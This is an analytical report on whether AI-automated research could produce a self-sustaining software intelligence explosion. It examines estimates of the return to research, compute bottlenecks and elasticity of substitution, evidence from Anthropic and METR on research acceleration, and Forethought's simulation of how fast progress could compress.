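The simple loop also assumes that research requires only thinking. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute as a possible bottleneck separate from the inference compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models. Economists usually describe two inputs of this sort with the following formula, where I is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or automated:

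I = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K and L are measured as multiples of their present levels. The weight γ (gamma) is the percentage by which effort would rise today if computing power rose by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. When σ equals one, the formula simplifies to K^γ · L^(1−γ).

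In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means for automated research. The table translates their conditions into λ and β and adds the effect of extra labour when computing power is fixed, with γ set to two thirds (own arithmetic).

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Condition for lasting acceleration |
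|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | β below zero |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | β below zero |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit | r above 3 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | no limit | r above 1 |

If σ is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, because they end up waiting for experiments. Progress can then keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then also be enough for an intelligence explosion.

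At σ = 1, effort can grow without limit, but doubling labour less than doubles it, so the return needed for acceleration rises from one to 1/(1 − γ). When σ is above one, the scarcity of computing power stops mattering in the long run, and the threshold is still one. The correction therefore either lowers r or leaves it unchanged.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wanted to do. In that case, with w for wages and p for the price of computing power,

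ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

and σ is the slope of a straight line. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and computing power easy to substitute.

Their other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips have become cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if researchers couldn't do without these experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable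 from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Chance can't explain the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu also report larger standard errors that allow for mistakes in the underlying data. Even with these, the 95 per cent intervals are 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7 (own arithmetic), so they don't overlap and neither contains one. The answer depends on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments near the frontier.

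The data are too rough to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing, so they set it at a third of each company's training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which final training runs used only a tenth of research computing. If the fraction is wrong by the same factor throughout, the first estimate isn't affected. The second is more sensitive to the error, because a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

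They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but the case for easy substitution is weaker than that suggests. When they calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one. With data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.7 (own arithmetic). The estimate based on near-frontier experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 throughout, although its stability may be partly due to the constant fraction.

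### Dividing the return by three

Ho and Whitfill take the intermediate case, σ = 1, in the appendix to their post on the need for experiments. With experimental compute fixed, only the labour part of effort can grow, so the return that matters is

(1 − ε) · λ/β

where ε, computing power's share of research spending, does the job of γ. Their value of about two thirds cuts every estimate of r to a third. Their figure of 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and spending becomes 0.32. Their medians from counting papers, which Tadepalli lists as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, become 0.63 and 0.42.

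Ho and Whitfill conclude that the adjustment puts all their estimates below one. This is true of the central estimates, but the 90 per cent interval for language models still reaches just past one. The adjustment lowers it from 1.07–3.21 to 0.36–1.07 (this report's calculation).

Several of the inputs to the 0.96 are rough and should be checked. The figure for computing power is the growth in OpenAI's spending on it, about 3.7-fold a year, which understates real growth if each dollar buys more computation every year. But Ho and Whitfill also say that OpenAI had "more than doubled" its stock of computing power in the previous year and that AI companies were almost doubling their staff, which suggests slower growth than they assumed. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row (own arithmetic).

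| Inputs | r before the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Computing share of 0.59, the low end of their range | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Computing share of 0.75, the high end | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| A dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Staff and computing power both double each year | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
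| The last two changes together | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The conclusion holds under any single change but not when the two most favourable ones are combined. It also depends on using a spending share to measure how much computing power contributes. That works only if companies divide their budgets well and pay the same price for each additional chip or researcher.

Eth and Davidson made a smaller adjustment. They halved their range for r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which is what the formula gives when computing power and labour matter equally. They also name an effect that would lower r further. While the stock of chips was growing, researchers could look for algorithms at scales nobody had tried, where easy ideas were still available. With a fixed stock, that supply would stop, and β would be higher than in the historical data by an amount nobody has measured.

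### Could better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments?

Tom Davidson replies to the computing objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from economic studies of other industries, which he says put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 (converted here from his related parameter ρ). If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited AI researchers could then speed up software progress by at most 2-fold to 100-fold, depending on σ.

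Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 doubtful. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He concludes that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

The limit depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights and σ at 0.83, it is 32. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's adjustment, the limit falls to 7.6, which Davidson would call implausible. A limit of 30 or more would then require a σ of at least 0.89 (own arithmetic).

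He distrusts estimates from other industries for several reasons. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research would change it by orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast AI systems might reorganise research this way in days or weeks.

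The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Forethought's note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising all of a company's researchers to the level of its best would make progress six times as fast. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would speed up research only 5.7-fold (own arithmetic). If the median guess is right, either σ is higher or more talented researchers can do things that extra workers can't. However, only eight people were surveyed, and they were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

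Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself, and that better algorithms allow more experiments with the same computing power. If the number of experiments it can run grows as fast as the number of AI researchers it can run, both inputs grow in proportion to A. Research effort then also grows in proportion to A, and the threshold for r returns to one whatever the value of σ.

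This argument also lowers the historical estimate of r. Past experiments also came to need less compute over time, so real research effort grew faster than chips and staff did. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, r falls from 0.96 to 0.58, which is higher than the 0.32 that remains after their adjustment but still below one.

When σ is one, allowing for experiments needing less compute over time can never move the result across the threshold, because it adds the same amount to the growth the loop produces and the growth it requires (own arithmetic). Davidson's argument matters more if σ is below one, where the falling compute requirement removes the ceiling on effort, or if AI researchers would reduce that requirement faster than people have.

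A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. When algorithms improve, companies use the savings to train better models, so experiments informative about those models need as much computing power as before. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI computing power, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet software progress didn't slow down. This second answer is suggestive, but the leading companies' own computing power may have kept up with their training runs better than the world's stock did.

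Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, learning from runs a thousandth of the size gives a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments and doesn't change the condition for acceleration. That condition would change only if the smallest useful experiment kept shrinking relative to the frontier as AI improved, and the GPT-4 result shows only how small it was at one time.

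Forethought's note concludes that scarce computing power probably wouldn't block an intelligence explosion in its early stages, though it might after several orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson bases the point about early stages on the similar speeds when σ is 0.83 and when it is 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

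However, research could be running at ten times its old speed and already be slowing down. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast. But labour contributes less and less to effort as it becomes more plentiful, so the r needed for further acceleration rises from 2 at the start to 2.6 after a tenfold increase in labour and 5 after a thousandfold increase (own arithmetic).

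### Trials that could measure substitution

More years of company records would probably not settle the value of σ, because computing power per researcher and the size of the largest models have risen together. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising computing budgets, which would break that link. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ, and they intend to estimate β and λ as well.

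Varying the budgets alone would mainly measure γ, the value of extra computing power. To estimate σ, experimenters also have to vary the amount of labour and measure how much less an extra researcher achieves when computing power is scarce. AI agents could help, since a laboratory can run a hundred copies of an agent far more easily than it can hire a hundred people.

The possible results are far enough apart to distinguish. With a hundred times the labour and the same computing power, effort should rise 2.3-fold if σ is 0.71, 4.6-fold if it is 1 and 20-fold if it is 2.58. However, a trial would observe progress instead of effort, and if λ were 0.5, progress would rise only 1.5-fold, 2.2-fold and 4.5-fold respectively (own arithmetic). To measure λ, the trial would therefore need another group with both inputs increased in equal proportion.

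Ho and Whitfill also suggest scaling experiments, in which researchers find improvements in small training runs and test whether the gains hold in larger ones. If they usually do, scarce computing power would be less of an obstacle. They also propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, and would consider runaway progress less likely if most of it did. Without running any experiments, researchers could also check whether major advances come mostly from the companies with the most computing power or from the same few researchers.

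Trials would be expensive at the frontier, and short ones would miss any gradual reorganisation of research around plentiful labour, so they could underestimate σ. An estimate of σ also wouldn't account for research steps that have to happen in sequence. To handle such steps, Ho and Whitfill mention economist Phil Trammell's alternative to the Jones law, in which a sudden increase in researchers can't cause a sudden jump in software, but they add that it is harder to estimate.

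### Research that weak AI systems cannot do

The Jones law adds up research effort as if enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates efficiency from capability.

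In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can do a share α of them. People do the rest. Capability is this share, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks that AI can handle. Both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)  and  efficiency = c · A^η

The number of human researchers and the amount of inference compute are fixed. Research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution τ (tau) below one. Tadepalli calls this elasticity σ, but his model leaves out experiments, so his σ covers only substitution between research tasks.

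Two limits then apply to research output. Output can't exceed the combined work of people and AI systems, however many tasks the AI systems can do. Nor can it exceed a multiple of what people produce alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−τ))

With his central value of 0.61 for τ, AI systems that can do half of all tasks can raise research output at most 5.9-fold, even if they cost nothing to run. At 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold (own arithmetic). Lasting acceleration requires both limits to rise fast enough, which gives two conditions:

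λη/β > 1  and  λμ/((1 − τ) · β) > 1

The first ratio is the efficiency return, this model's equivalent of r, and the second is the capability return. Whether growth speeds up depends on the smaller of the two. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit progress on everything else. If only capability improves fast enough, a nearly fixed workforce has to cover more tasks while ideas get harder to find.

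The efficiency return is Tadepalli's r of 1.07. For the capability return he uses METR's time horizon. To estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, he fits a Pareto distribution, a curve with many short tasks and a few very long ones, to METR's tasks. This lets him convert a longer horizon into a larger automated share. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

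METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power, and calculates a capability return of 3.45. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, give a median of 2.01 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Adding a second condition can only make acceleration harder, but here the effect is small. The smaller of the two returns has a median of 0.99, compared with 1.07 for the efficiency return. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the likely bottleneck.

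That ranking depends on little data. The curve for long tasks is fitted to the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than an hour reduces the capability return from 3.45 to 1.4. Nobody has estimated τ for AI research, and setting it to zero, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, has about the same effect. Making both changes reduces the return to 0.5 (own arithmetic). METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored, unlike much research, so the horizon may overstate how quickly AI systems are taking over the remaining work.

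The model could also understate the case for acceleration. It would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that task. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it doesn't describe fully automated research, where the capability condition would disappear. An analyst should check for overlap before combining this correction with the doubling of r that Eth and Davidson allow for gains in capability, because Tadepalli already counts better performance on a task as efficiency and the same improvement could be counted twice.

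Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, more than all his other inputs combined. But this result holds only within his model, which leaves out experiments. Switching from training to running efficiency raises r by about a fifth, and adding the capability condition lowers it by less than a tenth. The correction for experimental compute could leave r unchanged, divide it by three or make it irrelevant, depending on σ. The only direct study estimates σ at either 2.58 or about zero.

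## Checking the whole feedback loop against recent data

The corrections for running costs, experiments and missing capabilities adapt r to a future where AI systems do the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but is getting stronger.

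### Three links in the loop

In their model, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort makes algorithms more efficient. Each link has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if

r · (response of effort to capability) · (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

This condition is equivalent to the one on the total elasticity. The total is now 1 − β plus λ times the two responses, so it exceeds one when that last term exceeds β. Dividing both sides by β gives the product above.

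The return to research, r, is still λ/β. The response of effort to capability is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI systems become 1 per cent more capable, with the company's staff and chips held fixed. The response of capability to efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with training compute held fixed.

The simple model of full automation implicitly assumes that the two responses multiply to one, because doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. If 1 per cent more efficiency currently adds only half a per cent to research effort, r has to be above two for the loop to sustain itself. An r of 1.4 could therefore be too low today but high enough once AI systems do all the research.

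### The missing number

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so the response of effort is roughly the percentage rise in research effort per index point. Using another scale would change the two responses in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

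They set r at 1, reasoning that efficiency and research effort each tripled every year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the slope of a line relating index scores to the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling compute adds 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15 (own arithmetic). They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

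The paper has almost no evidence on the response of effort, so it calculates how large that response would need to be. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, the response has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per index point. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. In February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9 per cent per point over 16 points. The gain and the points don't quite match, because the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. Two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR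 (2026), and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the verdict changes

The table shows the product recalculated with a smaller productivity gain and with an r of 2.1. Algorithmic progress of 10x a year would imply that r if effort still triples (own arithmetic).

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if r = 1 | Product if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
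| 4x | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2x | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |

If the fourfold gain is real, changing r alone is enough to reverse the conclusion. Reaching the threshold would require about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points if r is 1, but only a 3.2-fold gain if r is 2.1 (own calculation).

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, and even those may be inflated. METR's trial in early 2025 found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey.

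A fourfold gain for engineers would also raise research effort by less than fourfold. If labour makes up a third of effort and its elasticity of substitution with computing power is one, every product in the table falls by two thirds, and the highest becomes 0.39 (own arithmetic).

The r of 2.1 is also questionable because it pairs recent progress with effort growth from an earlier period. Suppose that AI systems doing research now take 10 per cent of research spending, and that their use grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled. Effort would then have grown 4.3-fold, r would be 1.6, and the product with a fourfold gain would be 0.90. These results are my own arithmetic, and the 10 per cent share is invented.

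A progress rate of 10x a year also fits poorly with the index. At a slope of 6.5, that rate should add 15 points a year, and growth in training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 4x to 5x a year, should add another 9 or 10. But Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Efficiency gains of 3x a year fit better, since together with compute growth they imply 16 to 18 points a year. For 10x to fit, the slope would have to be about 4.3 or less, which would bring the product below 0.8. The product stays at 1.18 only if Anthropic's training runs grew much more slowly than the industry's (own arithmetic).

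Averaging over 16 points biases the estimate in the other direction if the response has been rising. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of a fourfold gain, the recent response is 17 per cent per point and the product is 1.13 even with r at 1 (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

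More recent reports from Anthropic's staff are higher still. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both answers were right and the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the response would be above 15 per cent per point (own arithmetic). But the answers came from informal polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

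The value of 6.5 is the best measured of the three. But Gundlach and colleagues argue that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, and if they are right, 6.5 overstates the strength of the feedback loop.

The calculation leaves out two other loops. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly. AI systems can also find ways to run AI more efficiently, which makes more automated researchers available. This second loop could push the total above the threshold when the main loop alone falls short.

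There is some evidence that the second of these loops is weak for now. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

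The calibration therefore suggests only that the average response since early 2025 was probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, mainly because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. The response to the latest models could be much stronger.

### Is progress speeding up?

A more direct test is whether capability is rising faster than before. Anthropic has published several answers to this since August 2026, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

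Later estimates of the speed-up were at least 1.5x in Anthropic's late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and then 1.7x in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. The blogger thezvi lists both in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that public models alone could still be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying trend, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading.

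The most detailed test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

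The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1x to 2.9x across methods, and only 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

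METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. This matters less for the feedback loop, because optimising algorithms is also fairly easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate in such narrow tasks first. AI could then speed up its own development without similarly speeding up the messier work that makes up much of the economy.

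Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it's hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

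METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. If that is right, software has to account for the whole change in the index, so software progress has accelerated by more than the index has. If compute grew 4.5x a year throughout and efficiency tripled each year before October 2025, the growth rate of efficiency would have to be 3.1 times its old level for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. For the lower figure of 1.4, it would have to nearly double (own arithmetic, assuming that the index responds equally to compute and efficiency).

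### Why a faster pace doesn't reveal r

Outside inputs at Anthropic didn't stay fixed, so a faster pace alone isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. But AI's share could come from better systems or from the company running many more copies of them, and extra copies need chips, which are an outside input.

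Faster growth in research effort can greatly speed up efficiency growth even when r is far below one. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that r is 0.5, and research effort has been tripling each year. If the company then keeps giving AI researchers more chips, so that effort grows ninefold a year, efficiency will be growing 50 per cent faster than before after one year and 80 per cent faster after two. Its growth rate levels off at twice the old rate, and returns to the old rate if effort goes back to tripling (own arithmetic).

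One-off changes can have a similar effect. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes an earlier speed-up in METR's measure of task length to companies putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, and predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers other explanations for Claude Mythos's strong results. They might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. An unusually large increase in training compute could also have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later, although METR's findings now count against this as the main cause.

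Slower growth in inputs can also hide a strong feedback loop. If a company's chip supply or hiring slows just as AI systems begin to help with research, the growth rate may stay flat even though r is above one.

When r is slightly above one, the effect would be hard to see even with fixed inputs. If λ − β is 0.1, efficiency must double about six times before its growth rate rises by 50 per cent. If efficiency triples each year at first, this takes three years, and the growth rate rises by 12 per cent in the first year (own arithmetic). A change that small would be undetectable when estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method.

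For the same reason, a return slightly above one can't explain a near-doubling of the pace within a year. Most of such an increase would have to come from AI systems taking over more tasks, more chips to run them, or a much larger λ − β. METR's result is good evidence that AI is adding to research effort at Anthropic, but it barely helps determine whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

### What AI companies could publish

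To separate these explanations, analysts need to know how fast each input grew as well as how fast the models improved. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and share fairly easily. The table gives the main requests and the term each would help estimate more precisely.

| Data | Term it would narrow | Problem with current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Return to research, through efficiency growth | Outside estimates are uncertain |
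| Staff by role and seniority | Return to research, through effort growth | Headcounts include people who do no research |
| Experimental compute spending, by area and year | Return to research, and how quickly the response of effort falls | Known shares refer to computing, not all research spending |
| Total research spending, with a price index | Return to research, through effort growth | No spending series over time, and no suitable price index |
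| Spending on running AI for research | Return to research, and response of effort to capability | Almost no data |
| Trials of how much extra capability helps researchers | Response of effort to capability | Surveys ask about AI use in general |
| Results of AI agents on real training problems | Response of effort to capability | Benchmark problems differ from real ones |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Response of capability to efficiency | Estimates assume equal gains at every scale |

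The trials may be the hardest to run well. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trials of AI tools were systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate was probably a lower bound. A trial that gave everyone AI but randomly assigned an older or a newer model might avoid some of this bias, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would also measure the unknown term directly, as the gain in productivity per index point.

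Spending on running AI for research would be much easier to publish, and it appears in two of the three terms. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their budgets efficiently, how strongly effort responds to capability equals this spending's share of the research budget multiplied by the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them. Older studies suggest that one index point is worth the same as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers.

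If r is 1, companies would have to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers before the loop could sustain itself, even at the upper figure of 30 per cent. At 15 per cent, the required share is above 100 per cent, which is impossible. If r is 2.1, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half (own arithmetic). The 15 to 30 per cent range also needs updating, because it comes from combining separate studies of older models. But if a company reported spending 5 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers, its loop would be well below the threshold on any of these values.

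## Forecasting the speed of progress when r is uncertain

The probability of an explosion differs from the probability that r exceeds one, because the pace of AI progress also depends on how much research speeds up when AI systems first take it over and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. If automation makes software progress 32 times as fast and r is 0.8, progress slows from then on, but six years' worth of software gains still arrive in well under a year. If automation only doubles the pace and r is 1.2, progress accelerates at first, but AI as a whole never improves more than about 30 per cent faster than it did when companies were also adding chips (own arithmetic, using the model described next).

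### A simulation with four uncertain inputs

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine these quantities in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. From then on the company's computing power stays fixed and only software improves. Each doubling of software takes

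2^(p · (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the percentage by which progress speeds up when the amount of AI labour rises by 1 per cent. It equals λ multiplied by labour's weight in research. Their r is λ/β multiplied by the same weight, so it already allows for experiments that need computing power, and the threshold stays at one.

The first speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Since software accounts for about half of recent progress in Forethought's model, that average corresponds to software progress 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the combined speed-up was 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the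 easy improvements.

For r, they start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it five times, partly for the same reasons as Eth and Davidson:

- They double it to 2.8 for gains in capability.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- They lower it to about 3 for the fixed supply of experimental compute.
- They multiply it by 9/16, which gives 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger stocks of chips. The fraction comes from comparing Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months, which OpenAI measured at a fixed level of performance.
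- They subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that companies will have used up by 2030.

The resulting estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The third adjustment is smaller than their model suggests. The model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so if the two had grown equally fast in the past, the estimate should fall from 4 to 2. With that change, the remaining steps give an r of about 0.8 by our arithmetic. They defend the smaller cut on the grounds that the most informative experiments are nearly as big as the largest training runs, and that companies could not run more of these experiments even as they acquired more chips.

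Estimates of how far software can improve before reaching its limits are mostly guesswork, as Forethought acknowledges. Training the first fully automated researchers might take 10^28 arithmetic operations, while everything a person learns in a lifetime takes an estimated 10^24. Given the uncertainty in these figures, AI could improve by two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it learns as efficiently as people do. Davidson and Houlden add another four to ten because human learning is far from ideal. People see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things, and can't copy what they know into another brain. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent overall rate of roughly tenfold a year.

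The last input, p, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. At the median of 0.3, doubling the AI workforce speeds up progress by 23 per cent (own calculation).

### What the simulation finds

The simulation draws the four inputs independently for each run. The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution, so every distance from 6 to 16 years is equally likely. The other three have log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to ranges that span the same factor. For example, r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6, since both ranges span a factor of three.

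In 57 per cent of the runs, software progress compresses at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and in 18 per cent it compresses at least ten. Forethought rounds these shares to 60 and 20 per cent and warns against relying on more than one significant figure. For compression into four months, the shares are 41 and 12 per cent. A year of overall progress is what chips and software together have recently produced in a year, so three years of it requires six years' worth of software improvement.

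By coincidence, r starts above one in 58 per cent of the draws (own arithmetic), almost the same as the 57 per cent that reach three years. But the two groups differ. Some runs with a low r reach three years because the first speed-up was large, and some with an r slightly above one fall short because it was small.

With all four inputs at their medians, the model compresses a little over four years of progress into one. The table shows roughly what happens when one input moves to either end of its range while the others stay at their medians. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, rounded to whole years.

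| Input | Median | Range | Years compressed into one, low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up | 8 | 2–32 | 1 | 7 |
| r at the start | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Distance to limits, in years of progress | 11 | 6–16 | 3 | 5 |
| Response to more AI labour, p | 0.3 | 0.15–0.6 | 4 | 4 |

So r contributes most to the spread, followed by the first speed-up. The distance to the limits looks minor in the table only because that row uses an r of 1.2, at which progress slows long before it nears them. With an r of 3.6, software makes nearly all of the available 11 years of progress within a year, and the limits then determine the result.

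This is why ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than three. In 40 per cent of the draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, which rules out ten years in one whatever r is. In 35 per cent of draws (own arithmetic), r is above one and the limit is more than ten years of progress away, but about half of these still fall short because progress slows before it reaches the limit.

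### How r falls on the way to the limit

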